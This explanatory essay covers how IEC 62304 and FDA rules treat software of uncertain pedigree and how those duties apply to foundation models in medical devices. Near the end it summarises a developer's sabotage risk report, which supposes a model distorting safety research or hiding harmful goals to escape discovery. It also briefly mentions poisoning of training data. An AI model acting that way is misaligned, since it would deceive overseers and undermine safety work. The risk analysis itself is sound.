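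The term SOUP goes back at least to two reports that Adelard, a British safety consultancy, wrote for the Health and Safety Executive in 2001. According to *Reports*, Adelard's publications page, the Executive wanted to know how engineers could use existing software in safety systems and still comply with IEC 61508. One report describes the evidence an engineer is likely to find about a component. The other explains how to use that evidence to argue that a safety function is good enough. The Executive presented both as the authors' opinions, not necessarily its own policy.

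In these reports, SOUP stands for "software of uncertain pedigree". Bishop and colleagues apply the term to graphics libraries, compilers, operating systems and even complete products such as programmable controllers. To help engineers reduce the uncertainty, they recommend an "evidence profile" for each component that collects test results, analyses and field experience for reuse in the next project.

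IEC 62304 gives the acronym a narrower meaning. The current text is IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), called Edition 1.1, which combines the 2006 standard with a 2015 amendment. A software item, meaning any identifiable part of a program, counts as SOUP in either of two cases:

- It already exists, it is generally available, and nobody developed it for the medical device. Engineers often call this off-the-shelf software.
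- Somebody developed it earlier, and adequate records of the development do not exist.

An open-source database is SOUP under the first part of the definition, even though anyone can read its code and every change made since the project began, so the name is a little misleading. Albertella (2023), in *Engineering safety-critical systems with open-source software*, explains that safety engineers have still treated such software as a problem because open-source projects do not typically follow formal processes such as quality management. The second part of the definition can apply to a manufacturer's own work, such as an alarm routine whose author left years ago without documenting it.

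In its 2015 amendment to IEC 62304, IEC added a note that a complete medical-device software system cannot count as SOUP. Without that note, a manufacturer with poor records might have classified a pump's entire software as SOUP and met only the SOUP requirements. Adelard's broader term includes complete systems. It also includes compilers, which IEC 62304 excludes from SOUP because they do not become part of the device.

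### The duties and the safety classes

A manufacturer's duties depend on the software's safety class. Under Edition 1.1, the manufacturer assigns the class based on what could happen if the software failed, taking into account any controls outside the software. Software is in class A if its failure cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the outside controls keep the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it is in class B if the worst possible result is a non-serious injury, and in class C if somebody could die or be seriously injured. A part of the software takes the class of the whole unless the manufacturer can justify a different one.

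| Duty for each SOUP item | Classes |
|---|---|
| Identify it by title, manufacturer and exact version | A, B, C |
| State what it must do and how well it must perform | B, C |
| State the hardware and software it needs | B, C |
| Evaluate the supplier's published anomaly list | B, C |
| Consider its failure as a possible cause of a hazardous situation | B, C |
| Plan how to evaluate and install upgrades and fixes | A, B, C |

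A hospital ward might use a gateway computer that keeps each patient's prescribed infusion rate in an open-source database and sends it to the bedside pump. If the database returned the wrong rate, the pump could deliver a fatal dose of a painkiller. If nothing outside the gateway's software controls this risk, the gateway is in class C, and every duty in the table applies to the database.

The manufacturer identifies the software by recording its title, its supplier and a designator for the exact version. Team Consulting's *Using Software of Unknown Provenance (SOUP) in medical devices* gives version and serial numbers as examples of designators. For the database, "version 12" would be too imprecise if versions 12.3 and 12.4 have different defects.

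The functional requirement is that the database must return the latest rate saved for a patient or report an error. The performance requirement is that it must answer within half a second when forty pumps are connected. These requirements cover only what the gateway needs, which is a tiny part of what the database can do, and they are specific enough to test.

The manufacturer lists the processor, memory, operating system and file system that the component needs. These details matter because a database, for example, can preserve a saved rate through a power cut only if the operating system actually writes the data to disk when the database requests it. A different file system could break that assumption even if the database is unchanged.

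The manufacturer has to decide whether each relevant defect on a component's anomaly list could lead to a hazardous situation. Suppose the database project lists 400 known defects in version 12.4, and 380 of them concern features the gateway never uses. One of the other 20 occurs when the power fails during a save, which can happen because people sometimes unplug computers on hospital wards. The database's index can then point to the previous record, so the gateway would send the pump yesterday's rate. This defect clearly could lead to a hazardous situation.

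IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to evaluate, at minimum, the supplier's published list of known anomalies. If the supplier publishes no list, the manufacturer has nothing to evaluate under this requirement, so a project that discloses its anomalies creates more work for the manufacturer. A careful manufacturer would also search bug trackers and user forums.

The anomaly list contains only known defects, so the manufacturer must also consider how other failures could cause harm. The database could return a wrong or outdated rate, return the right rate too late, or return no rate. For each case, engineers work out what the pump and the nurse would do next. They might store a checksum with every rate to detect corrupted records, and keep the number of the latest prescription outside the database to detect outdated ones. A separate processor in the pump could refuse any rate above a fixed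 limit for the drug.

Only controls outside the gateway's software can lower its class. The checksum and the prescription number are part of that software, so they make the gateway safer but leave it in class C. The limit in the pump and a nurse who compares the rate with the prescription are both outside it. If these outside controls reduce the risk enough, the manufacturer can move the gateway to a lower class.

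When version 12.5 fixes the index defect, the manufacturer must evaluate that version before installing it. The new version may need a newer operating system and will have its own anomaly list. The maintenance plan must cover such upgrades and what happens when the project stops supporting the version in use. IEC considers maintenance as important as development because many incidents in the field relate to service or maintenance, including inappropriate software updates. Bishop and colleagues suggest trying new versions in less critical applications first, which also produces some field experience before they are used in more critical ones.

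### Why a long record earns little credit

When choosing the safety class, a manufacturer assumes that the software's probability of failure is 1. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical-device makers, quotes this rule and complains that manufacturers tend to overlook the sentence that explains it. The assumption is used only to choose the class and doesn't estimate how often the software will fail.

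The chain from a software failure to an injury has three probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{hazardous situation} \mid \text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{hazardous situation})$$

The rule sets the first probability to 1, and that is the only one a good service record can lower. A database with ten years of service without a failure therefore leads to the same class as one released last week. To reach a lower class, the manufacturer has to make the possible injury less severe or add controls outside the software. Suppose the pump's limit misses 1 in 10 wrong rates, and the nurse misses 1 in 100 of those the limit misses. Then 1 in 1,000 wrong rates reaches the patient, regardless of the database's record.

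Adelard's approach gives a record more credit, and part of the reason is a theory of how software improves with use. Take a fault that causes failures at a rate λ. If developers fix it after its first failure, the chance that it is still there after a total usage time t is e^(−λt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate is then λe^(−λt). A very active fault contributes little because developers have probably removed it, and a very quiet one contributes little because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case is in between, at λ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(et). For N faults, this gives a lower limit on the mean time to failure (MTTF). Bishop and colleagues write it as

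$$\text{MTTF}(t) \ge \frac{e\,t}{N\,d}$$

where d is the number of failures it takes before developers fix a fault.

Suppose the database was released with 1,000 faults, 100,000 copies have run for a year, and developers need ten failure reports to fix each fault. The formula then gives a guaranteed minimum MTTF of about 27 years for one copy. If the project then issues a major release with 200 new faults and every user installs it at once, the new version has only 274 years of total use after a day, and the guaranteed minimum is below five months.

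The pump manufacturer would have trouble defending these numbers. Nobody knows how many faults the database had at its release, and an estimate for one project may be quite wrong for another. The theory also assumes that the new use resembles the old. Most copies of the database might run in data centres with backup power, where a save is rarely interrupted, while staff on the ward unplug the gateway every week. Route 2S in IEC 61508 would require the manufacturer to overcome these objections, whereas the IEC medical-device rule avoids them.

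Years of use still help the manufacturer, mainly because other users have found defects that now appear in the anomaly list. IEC 62304 therefore relies more on a component's known failures than on its record of successful use. Popularity can also influence which product a manufacturer picks. Team Consulting suggests asking how widely an item is used, whether it has a safety certificate, and whether anyone still supports it.

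Ignoring the failure rate works less well when a device has no safe way to stop. Some patients need a continuous infusion to maintain their blood pressure. If the pump stops whenever the gateway gives a doubtful answer, the patient is protected from an overdose but stops receiving the drug. A hospital might accept that once in ten years, but not once a day. The database's reliability therefore matters a great deal for these patients, but the safety class doesn't take it into account.

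The rule also relies heavily on the outside controls. If they lower the gateway to class A, only two of the six duties in the table still apply, and the manufacturer does not have to evaluate the database's known defects. The manufacturer must verify that the controls work but does not have to assume that they fail. As with the Therac-25's missing interlocks, a class A gateway could become dangerous if a later pump leaves out the separate limit and the manufacturer forgets to reconsider the class.

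### The exception for legacy software

One part of IEC 62304 does take account of past use: clause 4.4, on legacy software, which was added in the 2015 amendment. IEC defines legacy software as medical-device software that a manufacturer legally put on the market and still sells, but for which there isn't enough evidence that its development complied with the current standard. IEC added the clause to help manufacturers of older products who had to show compliance to meet European directives.

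The manufacturer may follow clause 4.4 instead of redoing the whole development process. It first reviews feedback from users and its own staff, including reports of incidents and near misses after the product went on sale. It then analyses the risks of continuing to use the software, and compares the documents it has with those the software's class requires. It considers how much producing each missing document would reduce the risk, and writes those worth the effort. It needs records of system tests in any case. Finally, it documents the version and its reasons for keeping it in use.

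The clause lets a manufacturer with few complaints leave some development documents unwritten, but this does not contradict the assumption that software fails. The clause applies to a much easier case than reuse. The software stays in the same device, for the same purpose, and the manufacturer already receives the complaints, so most of the problems of moving a record to a new context do not arise. The manufacturer uses the complaints to find hazards and decide which gaps matter, not to calculate a failure rate, and the safety class still comes from the usual rule.

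A lack of complaints is still weak evidence, because a nurse who notices a pump running at the wrong rate may correct it without telling anyone, and a harmed patient may have been so ill that nobody suspects the pump.

The clause is also open to abuse. Christian Kaestner, one of the experts working on the next edition, says in Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, a webinar transcript, that people have "to some extent" used it to cheat. This is fairly easy because the definition contains no date, although IEC's introduction to the amendment describes software designed before the current version of the standard existed. Read literally, the definition would cover a product from 2018 that was legally on the market but whose manufacturer simply failed to keep records.

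### The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own guidance, *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices*, first issued in 1999 and revised in 2023. The guidance covers generally available software components for which the device manufacturer cannot claim complete control of the software life cycle. The ward's database fits this description, but the undocumented alarm routine does not, because it was never generally available. The FDA's term therefore does not include the second part of the IEC definition.

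Many of the questions are the same in both documents. The FDA asks which exact version is used, what the software does in the device, which computer it needs, how the manufacturer tested it, and whether a current list of its known problems exists. A manufacturer can answer most of these from a good SOUP file. The FDA also recognises Edition 1.1 of IEC 62304 for software life-cycle processes, as IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) notes.

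The IEC and FDA approaches differ more for dangerous devices. The FDA asks for its higher level of documentation when a software failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, and the manufacturer must assess this risk before taking any risk controls into account. Adding a separate limit to the pump could therefore lower the gateway's IEC class but would not reduce the documentation that the FDA expects.

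At this higher level, the FDA also wants assurance that the supplier's development methods were good enough, and it recommends auditing the supplier. The manufacturer should show how it would maintain the software if the supplier stopped supporting it. IEC 62304, by contrast, does not require manufacturers to find out how a SOUP item was developed. The FDA's recommended audit makes sense for a commercial operating system, but an open-source database may have hundreds of contributors and no single organisation to audit. The manufacturer would probably have to examine the project's public records or do more testing of its own.

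Neither document reduces these duties for software with a long failure-free record. The FDA does ask about the supplier's methods, so a manufacturer following its guidance may learn something about why the software has worked well.

### Do SOUP files become paperwork?

A modern device can contain hundreds of open-source packages, and critics can reasonably object that the duties produce files nobody uses. An engineer under time pressure might write "stores data" as the database's functional requirement and mark all 400 defects "not applicable" in an afternoon. This would fill in every section of the file without making the pump any safer.

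The way assessors check compliance encourages this. They inspect the required documents and assess the manufacturer's processes, but IEC leaves the format and explicit content of the documents to the manufacturer, so a poor entry can look much like a good one. The Johner Institute reports a similar problem with software requirements, which some large companies document in one version for auditors and another for developers. Companies that do this for their own software may well do it for software they did not write.

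When a database project announces a serious defect in version 12.4, a manufacturer with accurate records can find the affected products the same day. Without those records, engineers have to examine every product, including old ones whose developers have left. This justifies requiring manufacturers to identify the exact version even in class A, where few other requirements apply.

The other duties are worth the effort if the results change the device. In the example, the index defect gave engineers a reason to store the latest prescription number outside the database, and the half-second response requirement led to a test with forty pumps. An assessor could pick ten entries from the file and ask what design decision or test came from each. If the manufacturer can't name any, the critics are right about that file.

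Manufacturers can also analyse the software itself. In *Integrity Static Analysis of COTS/SOUP*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2003) describe how they examined the source code of commercial software in a safety-related system for unsafe language constructs and for hidden ways in which one concurrent task could affect another. This analysis was part of a wider programme to qualify the software. It takes far more work than filling in a table and requires the source code, so an open-source database is easier to analyse than most commercial products. Few companies could do this for hundreds of packages, so they would have to choose the ones whose failure could do the most harm.

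### Where the second edition stands

The second edition of IEC 62304 is still a draft, and Edition 1.1 remains the version to follow. Värri, Kranz-Zuppan and de la Cruz, in *IEC 62304 Ed. 2*, describe the aims of the first attempt at a second edition, which were to extend the standard to all health software and update its requirements, including on cybersecurity. In a note on a later draft, IEC (2021) records that the first attempt, circulated in February 2018, was not approved. The later draft also failed, and the Johner Institute dates its withdrawal to the turn of 2021 and 2022. CENELEC's *Health software* (2021), the European standards body's entry for that draft, lists a decision to drop the project, with a completion date of 24 March 2026.

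The current attempt is at the committee-draft stage, when national committees comment and the text can still change substantially. ISS's *Health software*, the project page of Serbia's national standards body, lists 25 April 2025 as the date the working draft was approved for registration as a committee draft. The next date on the page, 29 May 2026, is also for a committee draft.

In July 2026, the Johner Institute reported that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on the first committee draft and planned to issue a second draft within weeks. It expected a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029, slightly later than the IEC's forecast of October 2028. Kaestner hoped for 2028.

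Other published dates conflict with the project page. Critical Software's blog post *IEC 62304 Edition 2* announced publication for 12 August 2026. A later version of the post moved publication to 2027 but still claimed that the final-draft phase had begun in May 2026 and that the text was stable. A manufacturer who believed this might redesign its processes around wording that the committee is still changing.

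The draft keeps the requirements for SOUP. *Medical device software*, a project page from the British standards body BSI, refers to them in clause 8.1.2, as in Edition 1.1. The scope now includes health software with artificial intelligence, which could bring in pre-trained models, but it excludes data quality and the validation of an AI system's emergent characteristics.

One proposal affecting reused software would replace the three safety classes with two levels of process rigour. According to IntuitionLabs, the lower level would be only for software that cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, and any software that implements a risk control would go into the higher one. If the committee keeps this proposal, controls outside the software might no longer bring the ward's gateway down to the lowest level.

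The committee also proposes moving the legacy clause into an informative annex, which contains guidance instead of requirements. Kaestner says this is because of the cheating. The BSI page already refers manufacturers of legacy software to Annex G. Kaestner also says that manufacturers would have to control everything they need to recreate their software, which could include compilers and test tools.

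## What happens when a foundation model is treated as software of unknown provenance?

The definition of SOUP in IEC 62304 predates foundation models but fits many of them. A device manufacturer that uses such a model therefore has the same duties as it would with an open-source database. Some of these duties work quite well for a model, but others hardly work.

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that lists a patient's drug allergies for the ward pharmacist. The tool uses a large language model, which is a foundation model for text, to read the patient's notes. If the list leaves out a penicillin allergy and nobody notices, the patient could die.

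### Which models count as SOUP?

The company could download an open-weight model, whose supplier lets anyone copy the weights (the numbers set by training). Such a model is generally available and nobody developed it for the allergy tool, so it is SOUP under the first part of the definition. The MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, said in a blog post, *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), that many open-source language models would likely count as SOUP when a third party adapts them or uses them as a component in a medical device. It warned that the documents expected under IEC 62304 might not exist, or that the device developer might not have them. Such devices still have to meet the usual requirements.

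Training on medical text does not change this. In *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development*, St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues list many medical models that anyone can download, such as BioGPT and ClinicalBERT. They also cite Microsoft's warning that its healthcare models are for research and are not meant for clinical use as they stand.

The company could instead use a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers and returns answers over the internet. The MHRA's statement covers only open-source models. A hosted model is also generally available, but the manufacturer never receives a copy. Calling it a purchased service, and not part of the device's software, would be a poor reason to skip the SOUP duties, because a missing allergy is just as dangerous wherever the model runs.

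A fine-tuned model, which the manufacturer has trained further on its own data, is harder to classify. For example, the manufacturer can download the weights of the image model ResNet50 and retrain only the final layers for a new task. It can then treat the untouched layers as SOUP and the retrained ones as its own software. If the extra training changes all the weights, there is no such boundary. Further training can also make a model worse at tasks it handled before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The supplier's documents then no longer match the manufacturer's model. It is probably safest to treat the whole fine-tuned model as SOUP and keep full records of the extra training.

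### Applying the duties to a model

Manufacturers can identify an open-weight model more precisely than most software. They store the weights file and compute a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. For a hosted model, the nearest equivalent is to pin the version, so that the tool requests a dated release by name instead of whatever the supplier currently offers. But the manufacturer has to trust the supplier that the name always refers to the same thing, because the supplier could change a filter in front of the model, or the software that runs it, without changing the name.

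The prompt, the instructions that the tool sends with each request, also needs a version number, because rewording it can change which allergies appear in the list. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device applications, advises developers to control prompts as strictly as software.

The functional requirement is easy to write. The model must list every drug allergy in the notes and nothing else. To check this, the manufacturer needs a test set of real notes for which pharmacists have already listed the allergies. If the model makes no errors on 300 notes, the manufacturer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, but only for notes like those in the set.

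Other hospitals may write their notes differently. St John Lynch and colleagues describe Swedish researchers who used a language model already trained on clinical text to find adverse drug events in patient records. They had to annotate more data and refine the model considerably before its F1 score reached about 0.8. F1 combines the share of real events that a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. If both shares were 80%, the model would miss one in five real events.

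A high public leaderboard rank can't replace a test set of this kind. The published accuracy applies to one task with particular settings, and developers can inflate it by testing repeatedly on the same data. The training data may also have included the test questions, and a manufacturer cannot check this unless the supplier discloses the data.

The manufacturer has to record the operating environment, which includes the processors, the software that loads and runs the model, and the settings. One common setting, the temperature, controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Another limits the length of the answer. If the limit is too low, a long list of a patient's allergies will be missing its last few entries but may still look complete. The manufacturer chooses all of this for an open-weight model, but for a hosted model it controls only the settings the supplier exposes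 and may never learn which processors or serving software produced an answer.

The anomaly list is the weakest match. Many suppliers publish system cards or model cards, which describe how they tested a model and what weaknesses they found. A useful entry in a database's anomaly list names the conditions that trigger a defect, but a card might include only a warning that the model sometimes produces false statements. The manufacturer can't rule out such errors in the allergy tool, and it can't tell from the warning which notes will cause them. If the supplier publishes no card, the manufacturer has nothing to evaluate.

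A careful manufacturer could build its own list of the model's failures. Each time the model fails on a note, testers would record the note, the wrong answer, the model version, the prompt and how often the error recurs when they repeat the request. Engineers could then check for these failures in the next version, though the list would cover only those that testers happened to find.

The duty to consider how the item's failure could cause harm carries over best, because it does not depend on knowing how the model works inside. The allergy tool could leave out an allergy, add one that is not in the notes, or list a relative's allergy as the patient's. Engineers could show the pharmacist the sentence in the notes that each entry came from, which exposes most false additions. An omitted allergy has no entry to check, so ordinary code could compare the list with the allergy field in the patient's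 record, but this catches only allergies entered there.

Engineers can switch off many of a database's unused functions, but the manufacturer cannot remove a language model's unwanted abilities one at a time. If the allergy tool accepts typed questions, a pharmacist who asks about a dose may get a fluent answer that nobody has tested.

### Monitoring after release

Experts discussed this problem in February 2026 at a workshop of the AI Airlock, a UK programme in which companies and regulators test how device rules apply to AI. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports their views, which are not the agency's policy. The experts considered two products, TORTUS, which turns recorded consultations into clinical notes, and a health coach from the company Numan, which may in future explain users' blood test results. Both products could drift from their stated purpose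 into diagnosis. The experts thought disclaimers were not enough to prevent this and wanted technical limits on what the products can do.

The 2023 statement dealt mainly with the documents a manufacturer lacks before release. The workshop participants focused more on the period after release, and wanted manufacturers to monitor the model, the prompts and the clinical outcomes together. That makes sense for a language model, because a pinned version can behave differently when somebody edits the prompt or a new group of patients starts using the product.

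They also noted that a low error rate before release can still put many patients at risk once a product is widely used. An allergy tool that gets 1 note in 1,000 wrong would probably pass a 300-note test without an error. If hospitals ran it on 2 million notes a year, they would receive about 2,000 wrong allergy lists.

The participants suggested that clinicians and the health system could act as "smoke detectors", since lay users may not recognise when a product is operating outside its purpose. This approach works better for strange answers than for omissions. A pharmacist is unlikely to report that a list omitted an allergy unless the patient reacts to the drug.

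### When the supplier withdraws a version

A manufacturer that has downloaded a model can keep running the same file as long as the licence allows it and suitable hardware exists, just as the ward's gateway computer could keep its old database after the project stopped supporting it. A hosted model, however, stops working as soon as the supplier switches it off.

Suppose the supplier's retirement policy promises 60 days' notice and recommends a successor. The successor has new weights and probably new training data, so the old test results no longer apply. The manufacturer must rerun the test set to find where the new model responds differently. If engineers adjust the prompt to correct those differences, they must repeat the tests, because the new prompt may cause other errors. The manufacturer must also review the hazards and update the documents. If the successor is worse at rare drug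 names, there may be too little time to collect enough notes containing them.

A regulator may need time as well. Under the FDA's clearance letter for UpDoc, an insulin-management app, a change needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless it follows a change plan the agency has already approved (FDA, 2025). The FDA received UpDoc's application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app on 23 December, 85 days later. At that pace, a manufacturer that applied on the first day of a 60-day notice period would have no cleared model for 25 days.

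Hospitals may keep a device for ten years, so a manufacturer should read a model's retirement policy before choosing it. The manufacturer could negotiate longer support, or start testing each successor while the old version is still available. If the allergy tool loses its model, the pharmacist can go back to reading the notes.

### The case for a special kind of SOUP

St John Lynch and colleagues accept that third-party pre-trained models are SOUP but call them "a special kind of SOUP" that needs more guidance. Current standards do not require manufacturers to control these models more strictly than other SOUP. But a model can contain biases from its training data, and an attacker can plant misleading examples in that data or recover private records from the finished model. A reviewer can look for hidden flaws in ordinary software by reading its source code, but learns little from reading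 a model's billions of weights.

TELL 2.0 supports the assessment of cognitive decline through reading, writing and memory tasks. Its developers built it on RoBERTa, a general language model, and trained it in Spanish. A related product, MemoryTell, looks for memory problems in English. St John Lynch and colleagues use this example to warn that differences in slang, accent and meaning could lead to wrong results for some groups. The two products might well share much of their technology, but good results in Spanish would be weak evidence of how often MemoryTell misclassifies English speakers.

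They offer manufacturers a checklist covering the model's architecture, training data, original task, hardware needs, repeatability, security and performance across patient groups. Many entries concern how much documentation the supplier provides. If the supplier provides too little, the manufacturer should assume the worst case when testing the model. They suggest that IEC publish the checklist as a technical report, which would be guidance and not a requirement.

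The checklist suits models much better than the original SOUP duties do, especially its tests on unusual, noisy and deliberately wrong inputs. For a hosted commercial model, though, a manufacturer would have to answer "none" to many of the documentation questions. The checklist sets no threshold at which missing answers rule a model out, so a manufacturer could complete it and still not know whether to use the model.

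The Dundalk study also includes a short quiz of 44 people at a conference on medical-device cybersecurity in Boston in October 2025. Asked whether they used pre-trained models in developing their products, 30% said yes, 61% said no and 9% were unsure. Asked what such a model is, 43% chose "AI component", 34% a SOUP item and 14% an integrated software item. The study reports 6% for "other", so the answers total only 97%. If all 44 people answered, "other" should be 4 people, or 9%.

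The authors take the answers as a sign that the industry is confused about how to identify these models. That may be true, but the quiz is weak evidence for it because the options overlap. A model can be both an AI component and a SOUP item, so the people who chose "AI component" were not necessarily wrong. The authors themselves call the quiz only an early indicator.

### China's standard for pre-trained models

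China has a standard, YY/T 1833.5-2024, that covers quality requirements and evaluation for pre-trained models in AI medical devices. The T in its number means it is recommended, not mandatory. St John Lynch and colleagues found no equivalent in Europe or the United States. They compared their checklist with the Chinese standard and adopted some of its guidance, but their comments mix the standard's content with their own. One comment refers to requirements in a "Section 4" that does not match section 4 of their paper, so it probably comes from the standard.

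In this version, the supplier describes the model's version, structure, training data and original task. The supplier also declares how well the model performs on a list of qualities and provides evidence, and an evaluator then tests the claims. The evaluator checks repeatability by running identical cases several times. Numerical outputs must match or stay within the same range, and text outputs must keep the same meaning. The evaluator checks whether the model generalises by using data from outside the training set. To test trainability, the evaluator trains the model further with the supplier's settings and checks that its errors decline as they should.

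This approach avoids the main problem with the anomaly list, because the manufacturer gets measured properties instead of a list of defects that nobody can compile. But it depends on willing suppliers, and a company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of users has little reason to run tests for a few device makers. The one concession in the comments for a widely used model is that the format of its documentation may be adapted to the circumstances, but the model still has to pass the same tests.

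### What suppliers must disclose under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts some of the burden on suppliers. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose AI models, a legal category that includes most large language models, to give documentation to companies that plan to build those models into their own AI systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties. It must cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the tools needed to integrate it. Where applicable, it must also cover the type and origin of the training data.

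The maker of the allergy tool could use these documents to describe the operating environment and to complete part of its hazard analysis. They are less useful for the anomaly list, because the Act does not require providers to list the known defects in each version. The Act also exempts providers of free and open-source models that publish the weights and basic information about the model, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A manufacturer that downloads an open model, the case the MHRA had in mind, may therefore have no right to the documentation.

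The Consumer Technology Association, a US industry group, has written to the FDA about the same division of duties. According to St John Lynch and colleagues, it asked the agency to clarify what developers of foundation models must do, and argued that these developers should not be subject to the quality-system rules for device makers. Exempting them would leave the device manufacturer responsible for a model it did not train and often cannot inspect.

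### What the FDA has cleared

Most of the relevant devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires substantial equivalence to an existing device, called the predicate. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) identified 14 cleared devices that use foundation-model architectures or appear to. As of 1 May 2026, only two of the published summaries contained the words "foundation model". Both were for devices from Aidoc, an Israeli company whose software flags urgent findings in CT scans so that specialists look at those scans sooner.

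The summaries for clearances K252970 (FDA, 2026) and K253578 (FDA, 2026) describe almost identical studies. In each, three senior radiologists decided the right answer for every scan. The scans came from a different time or centre than those used to train the software.

| | K252970 | K253578 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings the software can flag | 11 | 4 |
| Test cases per finding | 280 | 280 |
| Different scans in the study | 1,769 | 772 |
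| US clinical sites | 6 | 6 |
| Scans with a finding that the software flagged | 94.0% to 99.3% | 94.8% to 97.8% |
| Scans without it that the software left alone | 95.7% to 99.3% | 95.9% to 99.3% |

About half the test cases for each finding were positive, far more than a hospital would see. Because the summaries report results separately for positive and negative scans, a hospital can estimate how the software would perform on its own mix. For a blocked small bowel, the software flagged 95.5% of positive scans and wrongly flagged 4% of negative ones. If 2% of a hospital's scans show the condition, 1,000 scans would produce about 19 correct flags and 39 false ones, compared with only 5 false flags out of 152 in the study.

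A missed finding does limited harm because the software never removes a scan from the normal queue or lowers its priority, so the specialist still reads every scan. This applies the SOUP approach by using a safeguard that does not depend on the model, although the safeguard would weaken if specialists came to rely on the flags.

Neither summary cites any record of how the foundation model or the earlier product performed in hospitals. Both use the same predicate, Aidoc's software for detecting tears in the aorta. They count it as a similarity that all three products were fine-tuned from a locked foundation model (one that does not change in use). According to Innolitics, the predicate's own summary called the software only a "deep learning algorithm", so that document did not reveal that the software contained a foundation model. Innolitics also describes the model as Aidoc's own. If Aidoc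 kept adequate records of the model's development, the model would not be SOUP.

UpDoc's case is closer to that of the allergy tool. On 25 June 2026 the company announced the clearance of what it calls the first medical software with patient-facing language models. The law firm alert *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, from McGuireWoods, and Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* both link the announcement to the December 2025 clearance. Innolitics, writing on the day of the announcement, was not sure that it concerned the same clearance.

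Adults with type 2 diabetes use UpDoc to report their blood glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or text. A separate part of the software calculates the insulin dose from a plan set by the patient's healthcare provider. Steptoe describes the dosing logic as a fixed algorithm and says the language model handles only the conversation. The model could still cause a wrong dose by passing on the wrong number, for example if a patient says "one fifteen" and the app records 150. UpDoc limits how much each recommendation can change the dose. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

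FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc marks both clinical studies and non-clinical performance "Not applicable". The agency relied on studies of whether patients and providers could use the app safely, and on software documents including requirements, test results and a risk analysis. The summary lists IEC 62304 among the standards referenced but never mentions a language model, so the public cannot see how UpDoc handled the SOUP duties for its model. Innolitics found no model name, version or settings in the public record. Press reports from 2024 had named OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. The FDA's reviewers may have seen more in the confidential application.

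The FDA also approved a plan for future changes to UpDoc. The summary mentions six categories of change but lists only five, including new insulin products, more languages and new ways to enter data. None of the five covers replacing the language model. If the supplier retired the model, UpDoc would have to judge whether the replacement could significantly affect safety and therefore needed a new application.

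Earlier use of the technology could have been part of the evidence. Digital Health Insights reports that a trial published in 2023 found patients using it reached the right insulin dose sooner and controlled their glucose better than those receiving standard care. The FDA's decision summary does not cite the trial. Innolitics says the trial ended in December 2022, three months before OpenAI released GPT-4. If UpDoc now uses GPT-4 or a later model, the patients in the trial did not use that model.

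## Can wide deployment of a foundation model support a track-record claim?

The FDA's public summaries for Aidoc and UpDoc don't include how many people already use the underlying models. A supplier might still want to cite that number as evidence of a track record, because few components in safety engineering have been used so widely.

### The argument from scale

OpenAI has reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT. Other companies also use OpenAI's models through its programming interface, which processes more than 15 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. Assuming a typical request takes 1,000 tokens, the interface handles a billion requests in about 67 minutes. People who doubted in 2013 that suppliers could collect enough data for SIL 2 were not considering products used this widely.

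People also use a language model for more varied work, such as questions about tax forms, broken code and sick children, whereas the chemical plants all used their sensor for much the same thing. The supplier of a hosted model can log every request and answer, while a sensor maker usually learns of a failure only if a customer reports it. Rare faults should also appear early. A fault that affects 1 request in 10 million would produce about 100 examples in a billion requests, but a hospital's own trials would probably never reveal it.

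A supplier of a widely deployed foundation model can argue that if the model had a serious fault, somebody would have noticed by now. Every proven-in-use argument has this form. The argument's strength depends on how likely users were to notice such a fault and whether their uses resemble the new one.

### What developers infer from earlier deployment

Developers already make track-record claims about their own models. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that the company's staff use heavily for programming. The model might misuse its access to an organisation's systems in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by distorting safety research. Anthropic rates this risk "very low but not negligible", partly because of its experience with earlier models.

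Before Claude Opus 4.6, customers had used Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.5, very widely and sometimes for important work. Anthropic argues that a model consistently pursuing harmful goals would probably have shown warning signs, and nobody saw any. It infers that its training tends not to produce such goals. Since Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in training and ability, Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 has them.

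Anthropic says that this track-record argument cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe. The argument requires a similar earlier model that was not dramatically less capable and that many people had observed closely. Anthropic also concedes that a model could hide its goals for months because it could not risk discovery, in which case good behaviour in use would not be enough to show it was safe. The company considers this very unlikely for models at the current level of ability, and it does not rely on past deployment alone.

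The inference about training rests on a small sample, which more users would not enlarge. A billion conversations with one model provide a lot of evidence about that model, but it is still only one product of the training process. Suppose a developer has released ten models and none has shown harmful goals. If the models were independent results of the same process, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of such models have harmful goals. In practice, successive models are hardly independent, and developers also have other evidence.

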